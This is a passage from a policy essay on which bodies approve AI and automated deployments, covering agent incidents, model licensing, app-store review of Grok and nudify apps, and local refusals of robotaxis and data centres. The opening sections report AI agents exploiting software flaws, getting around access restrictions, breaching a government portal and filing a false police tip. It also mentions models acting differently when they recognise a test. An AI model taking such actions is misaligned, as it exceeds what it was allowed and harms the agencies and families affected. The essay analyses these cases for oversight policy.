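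Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended action, alongside cases in which Claude exploited software flaws or got around access restrictions. The company judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact." It briefed the White House on those that involved American agencies, notified each agency, and said that it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. The Philadelphia case did have minimal impact, but that was because a spam filter caught the tip. A detective who received it could have wasted hours on it, or raised a family's hopes.

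The day before Anthropic contacted the police, its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, had appeared at an Australian parliamentary inquiry. He said Anthropic had found no unauthorized access to Australian government websites and would have reported any breach "within a matter of days or sooner." His statement was about breaches, not false tips, and whether Anthropic met the same standard in Philadelphia depends on when it discovered the tip. If it found out only in October, it reported the tip quickly, but its monitoring had missed it for more than two months.

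### The developer as the approving body

No public authority had approved either activity. OpenAI decided to run an unreleased model on the live internet, and Anthropic decided to let a model act on websites chosen at random. Each developer in effect acted as the approving body, and a public agency that had no part in the decision was exposed to the result.

The first condition for a mismatch clearly holds, and information moved slowly in both cases. OpenAI has since tightened its network restrictions, expanded its monitoring and added controls to block live internet access, which suggests that it would have decided differently if the information had moved faster. The Australian harm may not be the only reason for those changes, because OpenAI began its review after its agents had hacked Hugging Face, an American technology company, in July. Anthropic's change to its training is weaker evidence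 that it would have decided differently, because that change addresses several kinds of behaviour at once.

A licence that a developer needs only before release would have missed both incidents. OpenAI's model was not intended for release, and Haiku 4.5 had been on the market for nine months. Haiku is also not one of the most advanced models, so the Senate draft would probably not have covered it at any stage. Use-level approval would have missed both incidents too. Neither Services Australia nor the Philadelphia police had chosen to use the model, so neither would have applied for permission or tested it first. For an agent with internet access, the setting can include any website it can reach.

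Lawmakers could instead treat connecting an agent to outside systems as a deployment in its own right, whether or not the developer plans to release the model. The rule could require the developer to limit which sites the agent can change, keep a record of what it does, and check that record promptly. It need not require a permit for every experiment. The limits and checks would slow research somewhat, because models learn useful skills from the live web. But unlike a licence at release, they would apply to the decision that exposed Services Australia.

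### The case for approving the model

Use-level approval cannot prevent deliberate misuse, because someone who wants help making a pathogen will not apply for a permit to use a chatbot for that purpose. A public body can reduce that risk by examining what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold up, preferably before release. If the developer publishes the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall every copy.

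The organizations that use a model are also poorly placed to inspect it. The University of Michigan could compare Epic's sepsis alerts with what happened to its patients, but a hospital cannot tell from that kind of comparison whether a model would help an attacker, or whether it behaves better when it recognizes a test. The hospital usually has no access to the training data or the model's internal workings. Even if every hospital had the necessary access and staff, thousands of them would repeat the same test. A national authority could run it once, and every user would benefit if the developer corrected a fault.

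Above all, the victims of a catastrophe would include the approving body's own public. San Francisco's blocked streets barely affected the CPUC's budget or most California voters, whereas a pandemic would affect a national authority's voters, staff and finances within weeks. An authority that can foresee such a harm therefore has strong reasons of its own to prevent it.

These arguments justify a model-level decision about catastrophic risk. But that decision doesn't measure the ten mistakes a day in offices and hospitals, so a hospital would be wrong to treat a federal licence as proof of accuracy. Cruz has described his aim in the Senate talks as dealing with catastrophic risks that involve biological or nuclear threats. A licence limited to such risks is easier to defend than a general one, because the authority can test for them without knowing every use of the model.

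When one decision covers every use, a wrong approval or a wrong refusal also does more harm. In the example above, an authority that refused the model because of its harms in hospitals would cost the model's users a net $949,000 a day. That loss would be spread over thousands of offices that never knew what they had missed, which is similar to what critics of the FDA say about delayed drugs. An authority that feared blame for a disaster might therefore refuse too many models. Fear of lawsuits from developers could instead lead it to refuse too few.

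### Harm abroad

The claim that a catastrophe would reach the approver's own public is weaker when most of the victims live elsewhere. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population. Suppose a model's harms would be spread evenly over the world's population, but a third of its benefits would go to Americans because the developer and many of its customers are in the United States. An American authority that counted only effects on Americans would approve the model unless its total expected harms were more than about eight times its total benefits (0.33 divided by 0.04).

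For the most extreme risks, this bias hardly matters. If a model had a real chance of starting a pandemic, the American deaths alone would be reason enough to refuse it. The authority would make mistakes in the middle range, such as approving a model whose expected harm was three times its benefit. But few governments ignore foreigners completely, and even a little concern for them would make the authority much stricter. If it gave people abroad a quarter of the weight it gave Americans, it would refuse a model once the harm exceeded 1.8 times the benefit.

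This calculation does not cover the Medicare breach, because the harm was not catastrophic and occurred outside the United States. A licensing authority in Washington that screened for biological and nuclear dangers would have had no reason to consider what an internal model might do to an Australian statistics portal. None of the American designs, as reported, gives foreign governments a way to be heard.

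Australia had to rely on political pressure, which worked fairly well after the breach became public. OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Kwon apologized, said the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information," and promised to notify affected parties immediately in future. He also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches, in Australia and elsewhere. The government set up a task force and intends to bring in AI safety legislation in 2027.

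Australia had bargaining power that many countries lack. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic want public acceptance for data centres and research labs there. Even so, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear at the inquiry. Myanmar's civil society groups had far less to bargain with when they warned Facebook, and they waited years for a serious response.

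A country in Australia's position could also require developers to get its approval for a model before selling AI services based on it to residents. The EU has enough customers for developers to take the threat of exclusion seriously, and developers that change a model for Europe may well sell the same version in Australia. But Australia is a much smaller market, and the model that entered the Medicare portal was not on sale anywhere. If Australia had responded by barring ChatGPT, its residents would have lost a product because of what a different model had done in a test abroad.

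## Approval by a private company: app stores

A developer that wants to put a chatbot or photo editor on people's phones usually needs approval from Apple or Google. The two companies answer to their shareholders and customers, who may not include a woman whose face appears in a fake nude picture made with an approved app.

### How a store reviews an app

A developer submits an app with a description of its features and, if the app requires an account, a working login. According to Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, experts review every app and Apple scans each one for malware. Developers must keep their servers running during the review so that reviewers can try everything, and may not hide features. Reviewers can reject anything they consider "over the line," a phrase Apple leaves largely undefined. Google has similar rules, including a ban on apps that claim to undress people, even as a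 prank.

Apple requires medical apps that claim to measure something to disclose their data and method. In *App Review*, it also asks for proof of regulatory clearance if an app works with medical hardware. But its guidelines set no standard test for how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice or an image generator produces forbidden pictures.

Such a test would also go out of date quickly. Many AI apps send the user's request to a model on the developer's servers, and the developer can change that model without submitting a new version of the app. A dishonest developer can switch on a forbidden feature after approval, a trick known as bait-and-switch.

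Both companies have traditionally taken 15 to 30 percent of what users pay for digital goods in apps. They pay little when an app harms someone. In the United States, Section 230 protects them much as it protects Meta. In the European Union, a store can lose its legal protection if it knows an app is illegal and leaves it up. The Digital Services Act also requires both stores to assess risks, and new product liability rules could apply to a store that presents an app as its own.

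### Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. Around the start of January 2026, large numbers of X users began asking it to undress people in photographs. *Wyden, Markey and Lujan urge Apple and Google to remove X*, from Senator Wyden's office, describes sexual images of private citizens, including children, and images altered to show women being abused or killed. *Letter to Apple re Nudify Apps* (2026), from Senator Ossoff's office, cites an estimate of millions of sexualised images within days.

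On 9 January, three Democratic senators called on Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores until X had dealt with the violations, according to Reuters' *Democratic US senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off app* (2026). Advocacy groups made the same demand the following week. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia followed. The European Commission and the British regulator Ofcom opened investigations.

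Neither store removed either app. Apple said little in public, but later described its private dealings with the developers in a letter to the senators, which NBC News obtained in April. Apple had contacted the developers after receiving complaints and seeing news coverage, and had told them to plan better content moderation, 9to5Mac reported. It rejected the first update to Grok because the changes did not go far enough. After the next round, it decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but Grok had not, and warned that it could remove Grok, according to a passage of the letter quoted in iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff*. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* reported that Apple approved Grok after further changes. Indonesia and Malaysia had restored access within a few weeks, after X promised safeguards.

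Apple's approach had some merit. Removing X would have cut off many people who had never asked Grok for such a picture, whereas a threat could lead X to change the product without disrupting the rest of the service. But it is hard to tell how much the threat achieved, because several governments were pressing X at the same time. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) describes the changes to Grok as confusing and says users could easily get around some of them. Rejecting an update was also a weak sanction, since it left the previous version on people's phones.

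### "Nudify" apps

Grok was a general chatbot that people misused to digitally undress women, but other apps did little else. *Broken Promises*, a January 2026 report by the Tech Transparency Project, a research group that investigates technology companies, identified 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could do this. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Investigation finds dozens of AI “nudify” apps operating across the App Store* notes that 38 were in both stores, which makes 64 different apps. The count includes apps that put women in bikinis as well as those that showed them naked.

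The group explained its testing method in *Dangerous by Design*, a follow-up published in April. It uploaded AI-generated photos of women who do not exist and asked each app to undress them or to put their faces on naked bodies. This worked in 18 of 46 apps from Apple's store and 20 of 49 from Google's. The testers used only free features, so they may have missed apps that charge for nudity. The stores also helped people find the apps by suggesting search terms that led to more of them, and Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026) says that store advertisements promoted some.

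A working paper from Cornell and Georgetown suggests that the problem extends to apps with innocent descriptions. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used* reported that the researchers tested 155 face-swapping apps and found that 109 could make nonconsensual nudes. An app that can put a friend's face on a film star can also put it on a naked body unless the developer prevents it. A reviewer would need only two pictures and a few minutes to check whether an app allows this.

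In July, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps. The city could not withhold a permit from Waymo, but it could threaten Apple and Google with civil penalties under a California law that covers anyone who knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids deepfake pornography. The law also lets victims sue intermediaries, according to InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026). Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026) explains that Chiu based the case on the companies' payment systems rather than content moderation, where Section 230 is a stronger defence.

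The companies responded each time, but mainly to the apps that someone had named:

| When (2026) | What outsiders found | Reported response |
|---|---|---|
| January | 47 apps in Apple's store, 55 in Google's | Apple removed 28 and later restored two; Google suspended several |
| April | 18 more or recurring apps in Apple's store, 20 in Google's | Apple removed 15 and contacted the developers of six others |
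| July | 8 apps in Apple's store, 5 in Google's | Apple removed three and began closing their developers' accounts |

The January removal figures come from Bonifield (2026), and the April figures come from Shopifreaks' *Apple and Google promoted nudify deepfake apps* (2026). The Shopifreaks article also reports the Tech Transparency Project's suggestion that enforcement may be patchy because the companies take a share of the revenue.

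The apps more likely stayed in the stores because nobody inside the companies had a pressing reason to search for them than because of greed. Simple searches for "nudify" or "undress" brought them up. Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps* puts the January apps' total revenue at more than $117 million. At 15 to 30 percent, the two stores' share would be about $18 million to $35 million over the apps' lifetimes, while Apple's services business alone takes in more than $100 billion a year.

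### Age checks

Some states have made the stores responsible for checking who downloads an app. Utah passed the first of these laws in March 2025, and Texas and Louisiana followed with similar ones. The Texas App Store Accountability Act works in this order:

1. The store verifies each user's age by a "commercially reasonable" method.
2. It passes the user's age range to developers who request it.
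3. If the user is under 18, the store gets a parent's consent before each download or purchase, after showing the parent the app's age rating and how it uses personal data.
4. If a developer makes a significant change, such as adding new ways to spend money, it notifies the store, and the parent has to consent again.

A federal judge, Robert Pitman, blocked the Texas law in December 2025, days before it was due to take effect. JURIST's *US federal court blocks Texas app store age verification law* (2025) reports that he found it probably violated the First Amendment's protection of speech. He compared it to making every bookstore check customers' ages at the door. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026) and let the law operate while the appeal continues. The judges reasoned that downloading even a free app is a commercial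 transaction, because users provide their data in exchange. Texas therefore needed to show only a "reasonable fit" between the law and its aim of protecting children. The 4 June order is not a final ruling, and it does not bind courts in Utah, which is in a different federal circuit.

California's version is lighter and is due to start in January 2027. Whoever sets up a device for a child states the child's age, and the operating system passes an age bracket to the apps. Nobody has to show identification, and parents don't have to approve each download.

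The Texas law would do little about nudify apps, because the developer chooses the age rating and the store may rely on it in good faith. One app in the January investigation, DreamFace, was open to nine-year-olds in Apple's store, and a parent who saw that rating would probably have consented. The April report found 31 apps rated as suitable for minors, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. A girl's parents also can't protect her from a classmate who makes fake pictures of her by refusing to let her install the app, because his parents are the ones who would have to refuse.

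### How harm reaches Apple and Google

Harm to an app's users affects the store fairly easily, because people who lose money to a fraudulent app leave bad reviews, demand refunds and may buy a different phone next time. People shown in fake nude pictures made with an app have usually never installed it, so the harm to them has to affect the store in very different ways.

Victims often have no *information* beyond the picture itself. The Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney's lawsuit* (2024) reported that Yvonne Meré, San Francisco's chief deputy city attorney, said fake nudes carry no marks linking them to the website that made them. A victim whose picture was made with an app has the same difficulty, so she may not know which app to report.

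The stores earn money when someone buys the feature, while the victims pay for lawyers, therapy or a change of school. Ossoff's letter describes pupils who did not want to come to school because they were scared of what others would show around. There was almost no way to bring a legal challenge until California opened one, and no court has yet decided whether Chiu's theory works against a store.

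*Political pressure* reaches the companies quickly, although they have no voters, because legislatures set the rules they operate under and a scandal damages a brand that Apple sells partly on safety. In October 2026, Apple revised its guidelines to name AI-generated intimate images and restate its ban on bait-and-switch apps. The change followed a year of reports about these problems, according to Mendes (2026) in *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification*. Rijo (2026), in *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery*, notes that Apple told developers in its announcement to "proactively prevent and remove" such images, while under the rule itself developers who fail to act "may be considered" in violation. In November, lawmakers warned Apple and other companies to act or face legislation, according to AppleInsider's *Senators turn up the pressure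 on Apple* (2026).

There was probably a mismatch here, and the evidence for it is better than in the robotaxi case. Apple removed more than 40 apps after outsiders pointed them out, which strongly suggests it would have refused many of them if it had looked for the problem during review. Its written policy already banned these apps, so the weak route affected how hard Apple looked for them.

### Compared with a public agency

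A store can decide much faster than a regulator. Apple usually reviews a submission within days, while the FDA typically takes months to clear an AI device. Apple can also remove an app in every country at once, without notice.

The people harmed have fewer rights, however. A developer can appeal a rejection to a board that Apple runs, but a victim can only send a complaint. When San Diego's transit agency protested Waymo's expansion, the CPUC's staff had to answer in writing, although the protest failed. The store's decisions are also less public. California's DMV announced Cruise's suspension and gave its reasons on the same day. Apple found that Grok broke its rules and threatened to remove it, but parents had no way of knowing this for about three months.

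Defenders of the stores can reply that speed matters more than procedure when pictures are spreading quickly. A private company can act on a suspicion that would not satisfy a court, and no regulator can match its reach. But the power to remove an app in hours helps victims only if the company chooses to use it. In January, Indonesia's government cut off Grok while Apple was still negotiating or had yet to start. AppleInsider's *Senators tell Apple to remove X, Grok from App Store* recounts how the senators contrasted the stores' patience toward X with their readiness to remove ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents. The Justice Department had asked Apple to take that app down. A company that can remove apps quickly without having to explain why can therefore serve whoever has the most influence over it, including a government that dislikes an app's politics.

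### Would a legal duty make things worse?

Making stores liable for harmful AI apps could lead them to remove apps that do more good than harm. Suppose a photo editor is worth $100,000 a year to its users, does $20,000 of harm to other people, and earns the store $3,000 in commission. A store that pays for none of the harm would keep the app, even if the harm were $500,000. A store that had to pay for all of it would compare $3,000 with $20,000 and remove an app whose benefits are five times its harms. With commission at 3% of benefits, and leaving aside any effect on phone sales, it would keep only apps whose benefits were more than 33 times their harms.

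A broad duty could also strengthen Apple and Google, because they can afford to verify ages and test thousands of image editors, and a small rival store may not be able to. Governments would also come to depend on the two companies to enforce the law, which would make it awkward to reduce their power.

These are good reasons not to make a store pay for everything an app does. They are weaker objections to California's standard, which requires knowledge or recklessness, because a store that tests apps sensibly and acts on credible warnings should avoid liability. Lawmakers could be stricter about the stores' own advertising and search suggestions. Apple could stop suggesting searches that lead to nudify apps without removing any legitimate photo-editing apps from the store.

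### Websites and rival stores

Even a perfect app store review would leave much of the harm in place, because it does not cover websites. The websites in San Francisco's 2024 lawsuit had more than 200 million visits in six months, and Grok also runs on the web. By June 2025, ten of the sites had shut down and one operator had agreed to pay $100,000, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). Those results required a public prosecutor and took most of a year.

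Android users can install apps from outside Google's store. In the European Union and Japan, iPhone users can also choose rival stores, whose apps Apple reviews more narrowly than those in its own store. Under its spring 2026 rules, Apple checked these apps for hidden features and physical danger but did not apply its ban on pornographic material. Regulators opened the iPhone to rival stores to weaken Apple's control over prices and competitors, but this also limited Apple's power to block apps that harm people who never chose to use them.

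## The opposite case: local refusal and benefits elsewhere

One remedy for a distant approving body is to let the people who bear the harm decide. A city that could refuse robotaxis would not have to persuade a state agency that late ambulances matter. But it might refuse too often, like the city in the earlier numerical example, because the taxi drivers and blocked streets are in the city, while many of the people who would gain live elsewhere or never learn what they missed.

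### New York lets Waymo's permits lapse

Companies need approval from both the city and the state to test driverless cars in New York City, as Khalifeh reported in *Are Tesla’s Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?* (2026). Either government can therefore stop the testing. In 2025, the city gave Waymo a six-month testing permit, according to Khalifeh's *Autonomous Tesla Cybercabs hit the streets of New York City* (2026). The city let Waymo's permits lapse in spring 2026.

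*New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) names Mayor Zohran Mamdani, the taxi lobby and labour unions as Waymo's main opponents. In January, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed legalizing commercial robotaxi pilots in New York State outside New York City, but she withdrew the plan a month later after an outcry. As a result, cities such as Buffalo and Rochester lost a possible robotaxi service.

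The companies had influence too. Uber and Waymo spent more than $15 million lobbying New York state officials in the first half of 2026 (Jefferson, 2026, *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*). Lobbying on robotaxis probably accounted for the smaller part of that, because an Uber-backed group that campaigned on car insurance reported $12.7 million.

In *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*, Nessen (2026) quotes Bhairavi Desai, president of the Taxi Workers Alliance, who called robotaxis a threat "to the idea of this job at all." Sam Schwartz, a former city traffic commissioner who leads a transport research programme at Hunter College, fears a repeat of Uber's arrival, which filled the streets with cars and devastated the yellow cab trade. He thought Waymo's cars drove well but doubts that ten rival companies would all keep to the speed limit.

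The city's veto applies only to systems it classes as autonomous. In September, Tesla was testing its Cybercabs in Manhattan and Brooklyn without a permit, because a person sat at the wheel and the transport department counted the system as supervised driving. Tesla had not told the department the cars were there.

New York fits the theory of the selfish locality only loosely. The refusal hurt some outsiders, including Waymo's investors and perhaps riders upstate, but most people who would have ridden in the cars, or avoided a crash because of them, live in or visit the city. The refusal looks more like the FDA's supposed bias against new drugs, because taxi drivers know what they stand to lose, while nobody can identify the pedestrians whom safer cars would have avoided hitting.

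### Minneapolis and the human monitor

Waymo has been testing in Minneapolis with people behind the wheel, but has not yet carried customers there. On 29 September 2026, a committee of the whole city council voted 7–4, with two members absent, for an ordinance that would require a human monitor in every robotaxi. MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026) reports that the monitor would need a driving licence, that the company would have to pay them at least the minimum wage, and that the rule would start in October 2027.

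The council passed the ordinance on 1 October, and Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it within days. Overriding the veto required nine votes. On 15 October, seven members voted to override and five voted against, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*.

Supporters were concerned about jobs and safety. Council member Robin Wonsley argued that automation has a record of displacing workers and that the city should prevent this in Minneapolis. She also spoke of physical danger, and the council's vice president, Aisha Chughtai, had earlier said she would support a ban because the city should not let companies experiment on residents (Star Tribune's *Some Minneapolis City Council members want to stop Waymo driverless cars*). Hughes (2026), in *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos*, judged that protecting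 jobs was the stronger motive.

Frey's office called the ordinance "a back door ban" that would tempt the state to take away the city's powers. MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026) reported that he wanted the state to lead on regulation and called for "thoughtful regulation for safety." Other supporters of robotaxis point to economic growth, fewer crashes, and service for disabled passengers whom human drivers sometimes turn away.

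A monitor would have some safety value, since someone in the driver's seat could have moved the Waymo that delayed the ambulance in San Francisco, which nobody managed to do by phone. Monitors would probably help less with preventing collisions, because people who supervise an automated system for hours tend to stop paying attention. None of the reported terms would let a company remove the monitor after proving its cars safe, so the rule fits the jobs argument better than the safety argument.

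Putting a monitor in each car would also be an expensive way to protect jobs. Minneapolis's minimum wage is a little over $16 an hour, so staffing one car for 16 hours a day would cost about $95,000 a year, for nearly three full-time jobs. The same money could go directly to displaced drivers without requiring anyone to monitor the car.

The episode is evidence that local bodies do not always refuse. The mayor and the council answer to the same city, yet they reached opposite decisions. St. Paul's council asked its planning commission to study the subject first. San Francisco, where stalled cars have caused the most trouble, has asked for conditions and data.

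### How often robotaxis crash

Most of the published figures come from Waymo. Tangermann's *New Data Shows Waymos Are So Safe That It’s Almost Comical* describes the company's record over 96 million driverless miles up to June 2025. The R Street Institute's *Robotaxis Make Headway in California* gives the results of a 2024 comparison of insurance claims, which the reinsurer Swiss Re wrote with Waymo employees.

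The best independent evidence is from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund. According to its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS researchers took the crash reports that companies had sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and cases in which the automation was off, and kept only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes on public roads, 22 percent met that standard, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with no human supervisor.

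Schwartz's team at Hunter College compared Waymo's safety with that of New York's taxis and other hired cars, the comparison that matters most to the city. The team's first report, in July 2026, found Waymo less safe. After Waymo pointed out serious errors, the team retracted the report, and the revised version reversed the finding.

| Study | Waymo compared with | Result for Waymo |
|---|---|---|
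| IIHS, 2026 | 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places, against Waymo's 50 million | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes; 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Hunter College, revised 2026 | New York's hired cars | 62% fewer injury crashes; 87% fewer with serious injury or death |
| Waymo, 2025 | An average human driver over the same distance | 91% fewer serious-injury crashes |
| Swiss Re and Waymo, 2024 | Insurance claims for human-driven cars | 88% fewer property damage claims; 92% fewer bodily injury claims |

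All four point the same way, and there is no reasonable doubt that Waymo's cars crash less often than people do in the conditions where the company has run them. The size of the reduction is less certain. With only 64 crashes, the true figure could be anywhere from about 59 to 75 percent because of chance alone. The reduction also varied by city, from 76 percent in Phoenix and 71 percent in Los Angeles to 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its crash rate was 4 percent higher than the human rate. San Francisco is the most like New York of the four cities, although Streetsblog USA (2026) cautions that the lower figure there may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable.

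The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes two further limits of the IIHS study. Waymo did not drive on freeways in that period, so the results do not cover freeways, where California later found Waymo's cars entering construction zones. Robotaxis also often travel empty, so there are fewer people to injure in a crash, which affects the 81 percent figure for injuries more than the 68 percent figure for all reportable crashes. In addition, the IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, which volunteers its mileage, so nobody outside the other companies knows how often their cars crash per mile.

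eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports that Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon who analysed Waymo's data, compared the results to a medical trial that researchers stop early because the treatment works too well to withhold. The comparison is a good argument against indefinite delay, but a drug trial also records side effects, and an independent committee usually advises on whether to stop it. Robert Sumwalt, a former chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, told CBS News that the companies "need to be held to a higher standard."

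### What a year's delay costs

These rates allow a rough estimate of the injuries New York would suffer by keeping robotaxis out for a year. Waymo's 64 crashes in 50 million miles come to 1.28 per million miles. If that is 68 percent below the human rate, human drivers have about 4 crashes per million miles. If between a quarter and a half of those crashes injure someone, human drivers have 1 to 2 injury crashes per million miles.

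Let *M* be the number of miles, in millions, that robotaxis would have driven in the year, *r* the human rate of injury crashes per million miles, and *d* the reduction with robotaxis. Some of their miles would replace a human driver's, and others would be new traffic from people who would otherwise have taken the subway or stayed at home. If *s* is the share that replaces human driving, and each injury crash hurts 1.4 people on average, the delay costs

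*M* × *r* × (*s* − (1 − *d*)) × 1.4 injuries

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi miles (*M*) | 10 million | 30 million | 100 million |
| Human injury crashes per million miles (*r*) | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Reduction with robotaxis (*d*) | 35% | 62% | 81% |
| Share replacing human driving (*s*) | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| **Injuries from a year's delay** | **2** | **33** | **227** |

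The low mileage is roughly what Waymo would drive in an average city. Popa reports 500,000 paid rides a week across ten cities, an average of 2.6 million a year per city, and I assumed four miles a ride. The reductions are the IIHS's San Francisco figure for all reportable crashes, Hunter College's figure for injury crashes, and the IIHS's overall figure for injury crashes.

New York has around 50,000 traffic injuries a year, so even the high estimate is less than half a percent of the total. The US has a little over one crash death per 100 million miles driven, which suggests that the delay would cause about one death at most. In the middle case, robotaxis would not reduce injuries unless at least 38 percent of their miles replaced human driving.

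A single year's delay is therefore a modest loss, and a city could reasonably accept it in exchange for useful answers about snow or emergency access. The loss grows if the city never catches up. If its fleet would eventually drive a billion miles a year, and every stage of its growth came a year late, the city would in the end lose a year of the full fleet's benefits. On the high assumptions, that means more than 2,000 injuries the fleet would have prevented, and a permanent refusal would mean that many every year.

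### What crash rates leave out

The rates above count crashes, so they would not include a car that stops in front of an ambulance or one that drives through a construction zone and hits nobody. They would also leave out the Waymos that stalled in San Francisco's outage of December 2025.

How much this matters depends on how many injuries robotaxis would prevent. If they would prevent only two in a year, a few dangerous ambulance delays could cancel the benefit. Delays would have to be far more common than anyone has reported to cancel the benefit of preventing more than 200. Nobody has published a count of patients harmed by blocked ambulances, so a city cannot make this comparison properly. In a commentary, the R Street Institute sees "really no downside" to Waymo's expansion in California and treats the blocked streets as growing pains that the company has since addressed. Waymo did update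 its software after the outage, but the claim of no downside needs evidence about emergency response, which crash and insurance figures do not provide.

They also leave out lost wages. A driver who loses work to a robotaxi is really harmed, but unlike with an injury, much of what he loses goes to someone else, such as a passenger who pays a lower fare. Sharing those gains with him is therefore a better response than forbidding the service.

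### Data centres

The benefits of data centres, which house the computers that run AI models, go elsewhere. People all over the world can use a model that runs in a small Ohio town, while the town is left with the noise, the demand for water and electricity, and the loss of land. Residents can use the model just as well if it runs in another state, so those who vote against a data centre give up almost nothing as users of AI.

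On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Bonatesta (2026) reports in *Voters favored limiting data center development* that voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres, including 17 full or partial bans, and defeated 13 that favoured them. The one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement. Nine of the 41 measures were only advisory.

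Local voters' disregard for outsiders' benefits is only one possible explanation for these lopsided results. The 41 measures are not a random sample, since a measure is more likely to reach the ballot where opponents have organized. The hostility also extended beyond the host towns. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, cites a poll in which 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction. If the poll is right, moving the decision from the towns to a statewide vote would not have changed the result.

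Trapnell lists jobs, investment, new infrastructure and property tax among the possible gains, so residents had been offered something. But a data centre employs few people once it is built, and a town that grants tax breaks to attract one gives up some of the tax revenue that is its main benefit. Residents also feared higher electricity bills, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over pollution that Black environmental organizers had fought for years.

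A few places voted on terms instead of a ban. Perry, Ohio, will require developers of the largest data centres to give the community financial guarantees if they want certain tax incentives. Grove City, also in Ohio, adopted enforceable standards for a project's effects on the community and will put large developments to a vote. These voters seem to have wanted a better or safer deal. Ashville, Ohio, supports the other view, because voters there rejected a summary of terms meant to guide the village's negotiations with a developer.

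As Bonatesta describes them, none of the measures asked residents whether they would accept a data centre in return for a fixed payment. A vote against hosting one without payment doesn't show whether the voter would have agreed for $500 a year or refused any sum. The bans are therefore weak evidence that residents would reject a fair offer, though a full ban makes it harder for a developer to make one.

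### When to pay instead of refusing

A local veto ensures that the body approving a deployment also bears its harms, and it gives the city bargaining power. But it doesn't help people outside the city who would have benefited, or residents who don't know that they would have. The state may also take the veto away. OPB's *Portland moves to regulate robotaxis* (2026) reports that more than 16 states already bar cities from making their own rules for driverless cars, and that councillors in Portland, Oregon, are hurrying to write theirs before the state legislature meets in 2027. A city that refuses outright gives the state a stronger reason to limit how strict local rules can be, as Frey warned.

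Compensation can do better than leaving the decision to either level of government alone. Suppose that putting a data centre in one town rather than at the next-best site would be worth an extra $50 million a year to its owner and customers. It would cost the town $4 million in noise, water and higher bills and bring in $1 million in tax, a net loss of $3 million. If the town can refuse but may also accept payment, any sum between $3 million and $50 million leaves both sides better off. If the town's site were worth only $2 million more than the alternative, the company could not offer enough and would go elsewhere, which is the right result because the town's loss would exceed the gain. Without compensation, the town would refuse both projects, and a state that ignored the town would approve both.

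This works best when the harm is mostly financial, the people who suffer it are easy to identify, and the company can collect enough of the benefit to pay them. Data centres come fairly close to meeting these conditions, provided the money reaches the households beside the cooling fans as well as the town's treasury. Robotaxis are harder because a pedestrian who avoids a crash pays Waymo nothing, so the most the company could offer would be less than the service is worth. If a service needs the consent of every city on its routes, each city can also hold out for most of the gain, and the service may never start.

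Money also cannot make up for an ambulance that comes too late, so a city needs safety conditions for that risk. Payment is a good remedy for lost wages. A bill by Minnesota state senator Scott Dibble would charge a fee on each vehicle to fund programmes for displaced workers, according to Our Streets (2026), a Minneapolis advocacy group. It would also require an independent check that the cars can handle snow and ice before they operate driverless. Unlike the monitor ordinance, the bill would treat jobs and safety as separate problems, and a company with safe cars could still run them without staff on board.

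## Reporting harm back to the approving body

A state cannot set sensible limits on late ambulances, or charge a robotaxi company for them, unless it knows how often they happen. For a report of harm to change an approval, five conditions have to hold:

1. Someone with a reason to report the harm is able to do so.
2. The reporting rules cover that kind of harm.
3. The report arrives before the decision it should inform.
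4. The people affected can see it, so that they can correct it or act on it.
5. The approving body has to respond.

The table applies the first three to four existing systems. The EU's AI Act has two rows because it treats models and uses separately.

| System | What triggers a report | Who reports, and when | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
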